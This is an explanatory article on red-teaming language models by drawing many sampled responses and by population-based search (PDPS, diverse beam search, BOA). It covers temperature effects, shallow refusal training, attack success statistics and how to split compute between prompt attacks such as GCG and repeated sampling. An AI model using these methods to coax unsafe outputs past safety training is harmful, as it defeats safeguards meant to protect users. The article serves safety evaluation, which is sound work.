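# Searching for Rare Unsafe Outputs of Language Models with Diverse Sampling and Population-Based Search

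## How a model that usually refuses can still give an unsafe response

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train the models they release to refuse harmful requests, and a well-trained model refuses nearly all of them. But the model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different responses, and a request it refuses 999 times may get an answer on the thousandth. An evaluator who sends each request once will almost certainly miss that answer, but if millions of people use the model, one of them will probably receive it.

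Red-teaming means looking for such failures on purpose. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) define it as adversarially probing a model for harmful outputs, by hand or by machine, and then changing the model to avoid them. The practice began in American military simulations of the 1960s, which planners used to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). The model under test is called the target model. The judge, which labels the target model's responses safe or unsafe, is usually a classifier or a second language model, but sometimes a person.

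At first, people wrote the tests. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get bad behaviour out of a chatbot. At every turn the worker saw two responses to the same message and chose the more harmful, partly because the model's output is random and a second response doubles the opportunities to catch a bad one. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had already automated the writing in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One model wrote half a million questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters replied to each, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. When they trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies, the rate rose above 40%. However, training had converged on one trick, and 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible". Many more automated methods followed, and *On the Framing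 Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts dozens of them by, among other things, how many attacking agents they use.

Most of this work is prompt search, in which the evaluator varies the prompt, takes one or a few responses to each version, and looks for a wording that makes an unsafe response likely. In response search, the evaluator keeps one prompt fixed, which may be quite ordinary, and explores the many responses the model could give to it. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, call these methods input-space and output-space search and treat them as complementary. Response search makes sense only because a model samples its words, so the same prompt can produce different responses.

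### How a model draws its words

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and the cycle starts again. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write in this form:

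P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so sampling one unlikely token near the start can change the rest of the response.

Evaluators and developers can reshape the probabilities before each draw. The commonest control is the temperature, T, which divides every logit u:

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T)

At a temperature of T = 1, the software samples from the model's own probabilities. Any other positive temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. Suppose a model has only two ways to open its response, a refusal at 99.9% and the beginning of an answer at 0.1%. At a temperature of 0.7, the probability of the second opening falls to about 0.005%. At 2, it rises to about 3%. At 0, called greedy decoding, the software always takes the most likely token, so the answer never appears. Default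 temperatures cluster between 0.6 and 1.0, according to La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*.

Other controls remove unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. Min-p sampling, from *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. In the paper's example, a sentence about rainbows stops just before the word "light", and the model gives "light" 98.3%, "sunlight" 1.3% and "water" 0.1%. At a temperature of 3, these become 34.4%, 8.1% and 3.4%, and the rest is spread over many worse candidates. Top-p still keeps "water", at 3.8% after rescaling, while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", at 80.9% and 19.1%.

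Truncating the token distribution can hide unsafe responses from a safety test. In the toy case, at a temperature of 1, top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.05 both keep the refusal and discard the other opening. The rare outcome becomes impossible, but only under those settings. An evaluator who tests with tight truncation and finds nothing has learned little about a service that samples without truncation.

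The evaluator also can't just raise the temperature, because the output can become incoherent or incomplete. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the incoherence of unrestricted sampling to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together are sampled too often. La Rosa tested thirteen models on questions with checkable answers and found that six of them lost between 17 and 38 percentage points of accuracy on one benchmark as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. The loss came from responses that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer. Although such text isn't a refusal, it is hardly a harmful answer.

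### Why safety training leaves the unsafe response possible

Much safety training uses reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model learns to score responses as people would, and training then pushes the language model towards high scores while a penalty keeps it close to its original self. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible result of such training has a simple form:

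π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here π₀(x) is the probability of text x before training, r(x) its reward, β the strength of the penalty, and Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Training multiplies the old probability by an exponential, which is never zero. If the original model would answer or refuse a request with equal probability, and the refusal's reward is higher by seven times β, the odds of an answer drop from even to one in e⁷, or about one in 1,100. A larger gap in reward would lower the odds further, but no finite gap would make them zero. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also assumes that every output has a probability above zero both before and after training.

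Developers could aim to give forbidden text zero probability. Korbak and colleagues describe a target distribution that does this while keeping the relative probabilities of all other text unchanged, but they add that a language model's parameters may be unable to represent such distributions exactly.

A nonzero probability alone proves little, since no one will ever see a response with a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The case for response search depends on unsafe responses being rare but likely enough to find. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) provides better evidence of this. It compares safety-trained models with the original models without safety training, token by token, on harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. The two differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or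 "I apologize" on 96.1% of the instructions, and these openings accounted for most of its safety. The original model gave harmful outputs 68.6% of the time, but only 2% to 16% of the time when its response was made to start with a stock refusal, depending on the phrase. Conversely, making the safety-trained models start with a non-refusing opening raised their rate of harmful output from near zero to over 50%.

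Whether the model refuses depends on the first few words of its response, which are sampled at random. If 0.2% of responses open without a refusal and half of those become unsafe, the model gives an unsafe response once in a thousand tries on average.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the training data explain the pattern. People do not naturally write examples in which a speaker begins to comply and then refuses, and a model that consistently opens with a refusal rarely produces a bad opening for the reward model to penalize. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the pattern to a learning signal that is strong for early tokens and fades for later ones. The weakness need not be permanent. The training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did between positions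 20 and 100 of the response. In a model trained this way, a non-refusing opening should lead to an unsafe ending less often, which makes the search harder.

### The chance of at least one unsafe response in N draws

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define a prompt's query risk, p, as the probability that the target model, sampled once, gives a response that the judge labels harmful. This probability depends on the prompt, the model, the judge and the decoding settings.

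Now draw N full responses to the same prompt, none affecting another. Each is safe with probability 1 − p. Because the draws are independent, the probability that all N are safe is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, and the chance of at least one unsafe response is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each draw has probability p = 0.001 of giving an unsafe response, 64 draws will include at least one about 6% of the time, and 1,024 draws about 64% of the time. To be 95% sure of at least one, the evaluator needs the chance of seeing none, (1 − p)^N, to fall to 0.05. This gives N = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or 2,995 draws. For small p, the number needed is close to 3/p.

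| Query risk p | Chance in 64 draws | Chance in 1,024 draws | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 6.2% | 64% | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 0.6% | 9.7% | 29,956 |

Red-teaming studies mostly report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts for which the judge labels at least one response unsafe. This number can mislead because it is an average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over prompts that each have their own p, so it rises with N even if the model stays the same. It also depends on the judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight judges produced rates from 1.9% to 7.7% on identical responses.

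A 2023 experiment by Huang and colleagues shows how much a measured success rate can depend on N, the number of responses drawn per prompt. They proposed that decoding settings were themselves a source of unsafe outputs. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the experiment ran every prompt under 49 combinations of settings and drew eight responses from each, for a total of 392. A scoring model selected the most promising response, and the judge evaluated only that one. The success rate on one Llama 2 model was 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, a leading prompt-search method, which had a single response per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues object that this compares 392 draws with one. A prompt with a query risk of only 0.01 has a 98% chance of producing at least one unsafe response in 392 draws, regardless of the method's merits.

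They also reran the experiment with 49 responses from each combination of settings. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. Both can happen because query risk, the chance that a single response succeeds, can differ between prompts. Suppose one prompt has a query risk of 20% and another has none. A single response succeeds 10% of the time on average, and 49 responses will almost always include a success for the first prompt but never for the second. If both prompts had a risk of 10%, the average would be the same, but 49 responses would almost always include a success for either prompt. Higher temperature had a similar effect in the rerun, lowering the risk of many prompts and raising that of others from practically zero. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen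 (2025) likewise found on four different models that refusals flipped more often at higher temperatures, although overall compliance was lowest at 1.0, the highest setting tested. Larsen suspects that incoherent output may explain the low compliance.

### The waste in plain sampling, and the idea of a population

Independent sampling will eventually find any unsafe response with a probability above zero if it continues without limit, but most of what it generates may be refusals. At p = 0.001, an evaluator who draws 2,995 responses should expect about three unsafe ones and 2,992 others, most of which repeat one refusal in slightly different words. Qi and colleagues print a refusal that is 325 tokens long. At that length, the search generates nearly a million tokens to find three unsafe responses, and Hajra and colleagues point out that the unsafe responses are often near-copies of each other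 too. Most of this computation is avoidable, because a response that opens with an apology can usually be recognized as a refusal long before it ends.

The methods that use less compute start from that observation. They hold a population of candidates, extend or vary them at random, and keep only some, chosen partly for promise and partly for how much they differ from the others kept. In response search the candidates are unfinished responses, so repeated apologies can be dropped before the model finishes generating them. In prompt search the candidates are prompts, and the procedure resembles breeding. Selecting for difference helps if unsafe responses do not resemble refusals, and Hajra and colleagues have some evidence that they do not. When they plotted 1,024 sampled responses by meaning, the unsafe ones mostly formed their own clusters, with some overlap. Nonsense also differs from a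 refusal, so difference cannot be the only test. The candidates that remain after selection are no longer independent draws, so the formula above does not apply to them, and the share of unsafe responses among them is not an estimate of p.

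## Defining the test and measuring what plain repeated sampling finds

A finding of unsafe responses to 18% of prompts means little unless the evaluator also reports the prompts, the number of responses sampled for each, the sampling settings, and who or what judged the responses. Any of these choices can change the percentage a great deal, so the evaluator should make them before the search starts.

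### What to decide before the search

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the event an evaluator cares about, such as a violation of the developer's policy, from the judge used as a proxy for it. A definition of the event can be exact but useless, as in their example of a rule that a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus".

A more common mistake is to count every response that isn't a refusal. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each. A keyword check, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 100%, although some of the responses it counted were incoherent. The rate was 50% with a language-model judge that also scored how specific and convincing each answer was. An evaluator who doesn't fix the judge and its threshold in advance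 can choose among several rates afterwards.

The prompts need the same care. Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study and found ordinary questions among them, including one about how to use adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, there was only one that a model would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy by answering. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed, so a model that answers those two hasn't failed.

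The evaluator must also say whether the rate is a share of prompts or of responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) takes an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful output in four cases out of 328 prompts. The testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the four cases are prompts, so the rate is 1.2% of prompts. The share of responses that were harmful could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one harmful response, to 1.2%, if each produced five.

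The budget and the stopping rule depend on what the evaluator wants to know. To show that a failure is possible, the evaluator can stop at the first unsafe response. To learn how many kinds of failure there are, the evaluator has to keep searching and needs a rule for what counts as a different kind. If the goal is to estimate a rate, stopping at the first unsafe response biases the estimate. Suppose the query risk is 0.001, and an evaluator draws responses until one is unsafe, then reports one divided by the number of draws. Most runs take hundreds or thousands of draws, but a few end early and give a very high estimate. The average estimate is about 0.007, seven times too high. Fixing the number of draws in advance removes this bias.

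### Ten thousand responses to each request

Angell and colleagues measured how much harmful output plain repeated sampling finds. They sent 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five open models without adding any attack. Each model gave one greedy response to each request and then 10,000 responses at a temperature of 1.0, for a total of more than 15 million responses. A judge model scored every response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

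| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With more samples, the number of requests to which Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, gave a harmful response rose from one to 56. The order of the models also changed. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when there were few samples, but to more requests after about 1,000 samples per request. Neither order is simply the right one, because the last column counts how many requests can produce a harmful response and ignores how often they do. A request that produces one harmful response in 10,000 samples counts as much as one that produces 5,000.

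The result also depends heavily on the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 safe responses would mark 63% of requests as unsafe even if every response were safe. All five models are small and answer without reasoning first, so the percentages may not hold for the much larger models that companies deploy now.

Some defences hold up better against repeated sampling. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) drew up to 1,000 responses to each of 100 unmodified harmful requests. At a temperature of 1.0, the share of requests with an unsafe response rose from 12% after one draw to 71% after 1,000 for Llama 3.1 8B. It rose only from 1% to 13% for a Llama 3 model with a defence called circuit breakers, and from 1% to 9% for a Llama 2 model that Qi and colleagues had trained to return to refusing after a bad opening.

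A test that draws only a few responses per prompt misses most rare failures. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, concluded that about three responses per prompt reveal most of the failures an evaluator can observe, but they never drew more than five. A prompt with a query risk of 0.001 has a 0.5% chance of failing at least once in five draws, so the number of failures they found could level off while nearly all the rare ones remained unseen.

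Repeated sampling finds so much on its own that any more elaborate search has to beat it, but researchers have often compared their methods with a single plain response instead. One large study gave 17 attack methods about 50 attempts at each request and the unmodified request only one. Chouldechova and colleagues took that study's 160 prompts and drew 50 plain responses to each from Llama 2 7B, at a temperature of 2.0. They got at least one success on 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others less than 60%. Some of the 160 prompts were harmless questions, so 83% overstates the danger, and the two studies' judges were not identical. Still, the attacks were tested on the same easy prompts, and most of them scored lower than repeated sampling.

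### What it means to find nothing

Suppose an evaluator draws N independent responses to one prompt and all of them are safe. The query risk, p, may still be above zero. How high could it be before such a clean result became surprising? Setting the chance of N safe responses, (1 − p)^N, to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper 95% bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. If the query risk were above the bound, N safe responses in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* applies it to side effects that no trial participant had, and warns against concluding that the treatment cannot cause them.

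For N = 64, the bound is 4.6%. For N = 10,000, it is 0.03%. If people sent the same prompt a million times, the first bound would allow about 46,000 unsafe responses and the second about 300. So the 257 requests on which Olmo-3-7B produced nothing harmful in 10,000 draws may still lead to unsafe responses often enough to matter in a popular service. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) treats a clean result as a censored observation, meaning the evaluator knows only that the first unsafe response takes more than N draws. If each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe, the first unsafe response takes a million draws on average.

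Adding up safe results from several prompts can hide a higher risk on one of them. If an evaluator draws 64 responses to each of ten prompts and all 640 are safe, the average risk of the ten prompts is below about 0.47% with the same confidence, but one of them could still have a risk of 4.6%.

Kaur asks instead how far a clean result should shift someone's belief between two possible rates. Take 0.1% and 0.05%. The evidence is the chance of a clean result at the higher rate divided by the chance at the lower one:

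[(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]^N

With 64 responses, this ratio is 0.97, so the odds in favour of the higher rate fall by only about 3%. With 10,000 responses, it is about 0.007, so the odds fall by a factor of about 150.

All these calculations assume independent draws. When earlier responses in a search influence later ones, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts. If a population search finds nothing, the evaluator therefore can't use the number of candidates as N in 3/N. The evaluator can instead run the same search on models known to be faulty or acceptable. Suppose it finds a failure in 90% of runs on a model with the fault and in 10% of runs on acceptable models. A run that finds nothing then divides the odds of a fault by nine. If the search also finds a failure in 85% of runs on acceptable models, a run that finds nothing divides the odds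 by only 1.5, so a high success rate on faulty models is not enough.

### Dividing a budget between better prompts and more responses

With a fixed budget, the evaluator can draw responses to the original prompt from the start, or first spend something on improving the prompt. Beyer and colleagues treat this as a problem of allocation. The aim is to find the most harmful response possible while keeping the total cost within a budget B:

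Σₜ (cost of improving the prompt at step t + cost of the responses drawn at step t) ≤ B

The evaluator chooses the number of steps and how many responses to draw at each. In the five prompt-search methods studied, one step of improving the prompt took as much computation as generating 35 to 392 responses of 256 tokens. For GCG, it was 92 responses. With enough computation for 10,000 responses, an evaluator could therefore run 100 steps of GCG and still draw 800 responses. For small query risks, those steps are worth taking only if they make the prompt at least 12.5 times as likely to produce an unsafe response, since 10,000 divided by 800 is 12.5.

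Beyer and colleagues ran the five methods against four open models on 100 harmful requests. They saved the prompt from every step, sampled many responses to each one at a temperature of 0.7, and had a judge model score them all. They could then work out what they would have found with any split of computation between improving prompts and sampling responses. They compared these splits with the usual practice, which for most of the methods was to improve the prompt for the whole run and then take one greedy response. GCG used less than 0.01% of its computation on that response.

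Drawing more responses raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points for the same computation, or cut the computation needed for the same success rate by up to two orders of magnitude. Matching the usual practice with the least computation took 100 to 200 responses per request, and reaching higher levels of harm took close to 500, the largest number tested. Drawing the responses at intervals along the way instead of at the end made little difference.

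One reason for the gains is that most of the methods didn't improve the prompts much. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently produced prompts that worked better than the first version. Even GCG mainly made refusals rarer, and the responses that did comply were about as harmful as before. The safety ranking also depended on the number of draws here. After GCG, with one response per request, Gemma 3 1B gave an unsafe response to 25% of requests and Llama 3.1 8B to 32%, but with 50 responses the figures were 73% and 65%.

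Improving the prompt may matter more when a model is well defended. On the Llama 2 model trained to recover from bad openings, 1,000 responses from plain sampling succeeded on 9% of requests, while 50 responses after GCG succeeded on 37%. But GCG's 250 steps took about as much compute as generating 23,000 responses, and Beyer and colleagues did not test plain sampling with that many. They also tested only models with fewer than ten billion parameters, so the best way to split compute between improving the prompt and sampling is still unknown for a large, heavily defended model.

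### Comparing methods at equal cost

Two search methods should be compared using the same amount of computation, even if they produce different numbers of finished responses. For example, a search might generate 1,024 openings of 30 tokens each, discard all but 16, and extend those to 300 tokens. It returns 16 responses but generates 35,040 tokens, enough for 117 full responses. At a query risk of 0.01, 16 plain draws have a 15% chance of including an unsafe response, and 117 have a 69% chance. Comparing the search with only 16 plain draws would credit it with success that plain sampling could have had with the same computation.

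Hajra and colleagues report both kinds of comparison for their own method, which discards unpromising responses before they are complete. Discarding early let it match the success rate of large-scale independent sampling with 8% to 29% of the computation. When each method could deliver only a few responses, it did 26% to 40% better than independent sampling and another diversity method. This second comparison matters when people have to read the output, because their reading time depends on the number of responses.

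An evaluator can measure compute in tokens if one model writes everything, but should otherwise count arithmetic operations, as Beyer and colleagues do. They count roughly two operations per parameter for each token a model reads or writes, and another four if the method also computes gradients. By that count, a token from a helper model with 13 billion parameters takes thirteen times as many operations as one from a target model with one billion. The total should include any model that measures how much candidates differ, and the judge if the search uses it along the way. A method that uses fewer operations isn't always faster, because running time also depends on how many responses the hardware can generate at once.

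An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how easily a ranking of methods can reverse. On the model Vicuna 7B, they compared placing the request in a fictional scenario with repeatedly rewording it. With one response for the fictional scenario and up to 25 for rewording, rewording scored 64% and the fictional scenario 32%. With up to five responses each, the fictional scenario scored 66% and rewording 16%. Even then, rewording needed extra calls to the model to rewrite prompts and check for refusals. Rewording also used five starting points in the first comparison but only one in the second, so the smaller number of responses may not fully explain the reversal.

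The ranking of two methods can change with the budget even when both get the same number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested two attack methods on GPT-4.1-mini. The method that did worse with one attempt per request was ahead by the fifteenth attempt. They attribute such reversals to the effect already described for temperature: further attempts help most when many requests each have a small chance of success. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend plotting success against budget and testing the unmodified requests with the same settings and budget as the attack.

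## Searching the responses to one prompt by extending and pruning a population

Hajra and colleagues propose Progressive Diverse Population Sampling (PDPS), which starts 1,024 responses to one prompt and finishes only 16 or 64 of them. At a few points, it compares the unfinished responses and drops most of those that resemble the others.

### From 1,024 openings to 16 responses

Two lists of numbers control a run: how many candidates the population holds at each stage, and how many tokens the target model adds to each candidate. This is the schedule for a run that returns 16 responses:

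| Stage | Candidates | Tokens added to each | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 64 | 65,536 |
| 2 | 256 | 64 | 16,384 |
| 3 | 64 | 128 | 8,192 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |

The target model writes the first 64 tokens of 1,024 responses to the same prompt. A selection step keeps 256 of these openings, and the model adds 64 tokens to each. The next selection keeps 64 candidates and the last keeps 16, which the model extends to at most 512 tokens. In a run that returns 64 responses, the population shrinks from 1,024 to 256 to 64, and the model writes blocks of 64, 64 and 384 tokens.

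The model samples every token at a temperature of 1 with no truncation, so the candidates come from its own probabilities. Each survivor gets exactly one continuation, whereas an evolutionary search would copy promising candidates. If the model also finished every response that the selection dropped, it would produce 1,024 independent responses, including the 16 from PDPS. So PDPS can't, on average, succeed on more prompts than 1,024 independent responses would. If the selection dropped candidates at random, the 16 that remained would be no better or worse than 16 independent responses, so any advantage PDPS has over 16 independent responses comes from the selection.

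### Scoring a set of unfinished responses

The selection gives a score to a whole set of candidates. From the current pool it looks for the set A of n candidates with the highest value of

J(A) = (1/n) Σ q(s) + λ × [2/(n(n − 1))] Σ d(s, t)

The first term is the mean quality of the candidates in A. The second term is λ times the mean distance over all pairs of candidates, where λ sets the weight of distance relative to quality.

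Quality is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, q(s) = P(s)^(1/|s|), where |s| is the length in tokens. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the product is 0.045 and q is its cube root, about 0.36. Taking the root makes short and long texts comparable. The score is meant to penalize nonsense, to which the model assigns low probability, but it also rewards stock refusals, to which the model assigns very high probability. Hajra and colleagues considered using a judge's estimate of harm as the quality score, but decided against it because the search would then miss any harmful text the judge failed to recognize.

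PDPS measures the distance between two candidates as the angle between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It computes each embedding by averaging the last layer's hidden states over the response. The target model already computes these hidden states, one list of numbers per token, when it generates the response.

Take a pool with three nearly identical refusals and one outlier, from which the selection must keep two. The refusals have qualities of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.57, and any two of them are 0.1 apart. The outlier has a quality of 0.30 and lies 1.0 away from each refusal. The two best refusals score

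(0.60 + 0.58)/2 + 0.1λ = 0.59 + 0.1λ

and the best refusal with the outlier scores

(0.60 + 0.30)/2 + 1.0λ = 0.45 + 1.0λ

The second pair wins once 0.9λ exceeds 0.14, or when λ is above about 0.16. The score doesn't depend on why the outlier is different. It could be the start of a harmful answer, a refusal in another language or gibberish.

By the same arithmetic, a handful of unusual openings can survive among a thousand refusals. Suppose ten of the 1,024 openings form a tight group far from the rest. As long as refusals outnumber that group in the selected set, exchanging a refusal for one of the ten raises the mean distance. Selection by mean distance should therefore keep all ten among the 256 survivors, whereas random pruning would keep two or three.

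However, selecting for mean distance can keep near-duplicates and discard a distinct kind of response. Suppose two groups are 1.0 apart, a third group is halfway between them, and members of any one group are 0.1 apart. Two candidates from each outer group have a mean distance of 0.7. Replacing one of them with a candidate from the middle group lowers the mean to 0.6. A kind of unsafe response that lies between refusals and some other kind of text can be lost in this way.

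### The greedy shortcut and its guarantee

There are more than 10²⁴⁸ ways to choose 256 candidates from 1,024, so no program can score them all. Borodin, Jain and colleagues (2012), in *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Dynamic Updates*, trace this selection problem to work on placing facilities that should not be close together, such as the branches of a franchise, and to search engines that need results that are relevant and different from one another. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the best set.

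PDPS builds the set one candidate at a time. At each step it adds the candidate s with the highest value of

q(s)/n + [λ/(n(n − 1))] × (sum of distances from s to the candidates already chosen)

Hajra and colleagues state that the set built this way scores at least half as much as the best possible set. The guarantee requires a distance, such as an angle, that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that going through a third point is never shorter than going directly.

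The triangle inequality limits how much early choices can harm later ones. If x and y are two members of the best set and z is a candidate the procedure has already chosen, the distances from z to x and from z to y add up to at least the distance between x and y, so their average is at least half that distance. The unchosen members of the best set therefore still offer a reasonable gain in distance, whatever the procedure has chosen so far.

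Borodin and colleagues turn this into a proof, but for a rule with different weights. Their rule counts half of the gain in quality and all of the gain in distance. Write F for the quality part of the score, D for the mean distance, G for the set that the rule builds and O for the best set. Adding up the gains from all the steps gives

½F(G) + λD(G) ≥ ½F(O) − ½F(G) + ½λD(O)

Moving ½F(G) to the left-hand side leaves F(G) + λD(G) ≥ ½[F(O) + λD(O)], which is the guarantee.

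The rule printed for PDPS does the reverse. Adding a candidate raises the distance term by 2λ/(n(n − 1)) times the sum of its distances, but the printed rule counts half of that and all of the quality gain. Relative to quality, distance therefore gets a quarter of the weight it has in the theorem. With the printed weights, the same proof gives the guarantee for a score with λ divided by four. Hajra and colleagues use a λ of 64, so the theorem covers the score for λ = 16. They credit their guarantee to a 2013 paper by Dasgupta, Kumar and Ravi. The printed rule may well satisfy that guarantee at the full λ, but the theorem of Borodin and colleagues does not establish this.

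In the toy pool, the theorem's rule includes the outlier once λ exceeds about 0.08. The threshold is 0.16 for the exact score and 0.31 for the printed rule. A λ of 64 is far above all three, so the discrepancy probably makes little difference to the experiments.

### What the quality score can still do when λ is 64

At λ = 64, the pair of refusals scores 6.99, and the pair made up of a refusal and the outlier scores 64.45. The second pair would win even if the outlier had a quality of zero. If the pool also contained a gibberish response with a quality of 0.05 and a distance of 1.01 from the refusals, the printed rule would pick the best refusal first and then the gibberish over the outlier, because the extra 0.01 of distance outweighs the 0.25 difference in quality.

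Quality has more influence on the early picks. The first candidate has nothing to be distant from, so the rule simply takes the one with the highest quality, which will often be a refusal. For a set of 256, the rule after k picks amounts to ranking the remaining candidates by

q + 64 × (k/255) × (mean distance to the k candidates already chosen)

The weight on distance is about 1 after four picks and 10 after forty, and reaches 64 only at the last pick. If one candidate scores 0.3 higher on quality and another has a mean distance 0.1 greater, the first ranks higher for roughly the first dozen picks and the second ranks higher after that, so for most of the set the quality score matters mainly when candidates are almost equally distant.

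This does not seem to have harmed Hajra and colleagues' results. When they varied λ on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and one benchmark, AdvBench, the success rate rose with λ and then levelled off. Most of the candidates stay readable, probably because they are sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged.

Higher temperatures remove that protection. On the same model and benchmark, the success rate of PDPS peaked at a temperature of 1 and then fell, which Hajra and colleagues attribute to increasingly random text. Yet when they drew 64 independent responses from this model, the success rate kept rising with temperature over the range they tested. The selection step in PDPS may explain the difference, because it favors text unlike the other responses, including incoherent text. Even at the standard settings, one of the PDPS responses that Hajra and colleagues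 print as examples of unsafe output is barely coherent.

### Searching with a token penalty or a judge

Diverse Beam Search, the main rival in the experiments, is a variant of beam search. Beam search holds the B most probable partial texts, extends each with every token in the vocabulary and keeps the B most probable results. It involves no random draws. According to Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Diverse Beam Search*, most of the finished texts descend from a single partial text and differ only slightly. They therefore divide the B texts into groups, which take turns at every token. The first group proceeds as usual. Each later group ranks its options by

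log-probability + penalty strength × dissimilarity to the texts in earlier groups

In a simple version, a token loses points for every earlier group that has just chosen it. Suppose a refusal's first token has a probability of 99.9% and another token 0.1%. The gap between their log-probabilities is 6.9, so with a penalty strength of 1 and one text per group, the first seven groups choose the refusal and the eighth chooses the other token. The method can therefore reach a rare opening without having to sample it by chance. However, it compares only tokens, so it can treat two texts as different when they say the same thing in different words.

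Hajra and colleagues ran diverse beam search with one text per group and a penalty strength of 1. On Llama 2 7B with AdvBench prompts, only about 22 of the 64 responses contained any text, presumably because the penalty made many groups choose the marker that ends a response. Raising the strength to 64 left about 11 responses with text and lowered the success rate from 22% to 14%. But Vijayakumar and colleagues had found that values from 0.2 to 0.8 worked well for most tasks, and warned that too strong a penalty produces ungrammatical text. Hajra and colleagues report no results below 1, so their results may understate how well the method can work.

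In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) present BOA, a system that uses a judge to guide the search. They built it to determine whether the model, under given decoding settings, can produce a response that the judge labels unsafe and whose probability is above a threshold. Every long text is improbable, so they set the threshold as a fraction of the typical probability of a response of the same length.

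BOA first draws responses at random and stops if one is unsafe. If none is, it puts partial responses in a queue and takes out the most promising one. It tries every next token that the settings allow and discards any result whose probability falls below the threshold. The others go back into the queue with new scores. A quick check for refusal phrases removes obvious refusals, and a judge adapted to give unfinished text a numerical score ranks the rest.

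If BOA finds an unsafe response, that shows one exists. If it finds none, one may still exist, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, because the search covers only part of an enormous tree. Even a complete search would not bound the query risk, because the threshold applies to single responses, and many unsafe responses that each fall just below it could add up to a substantial probability.

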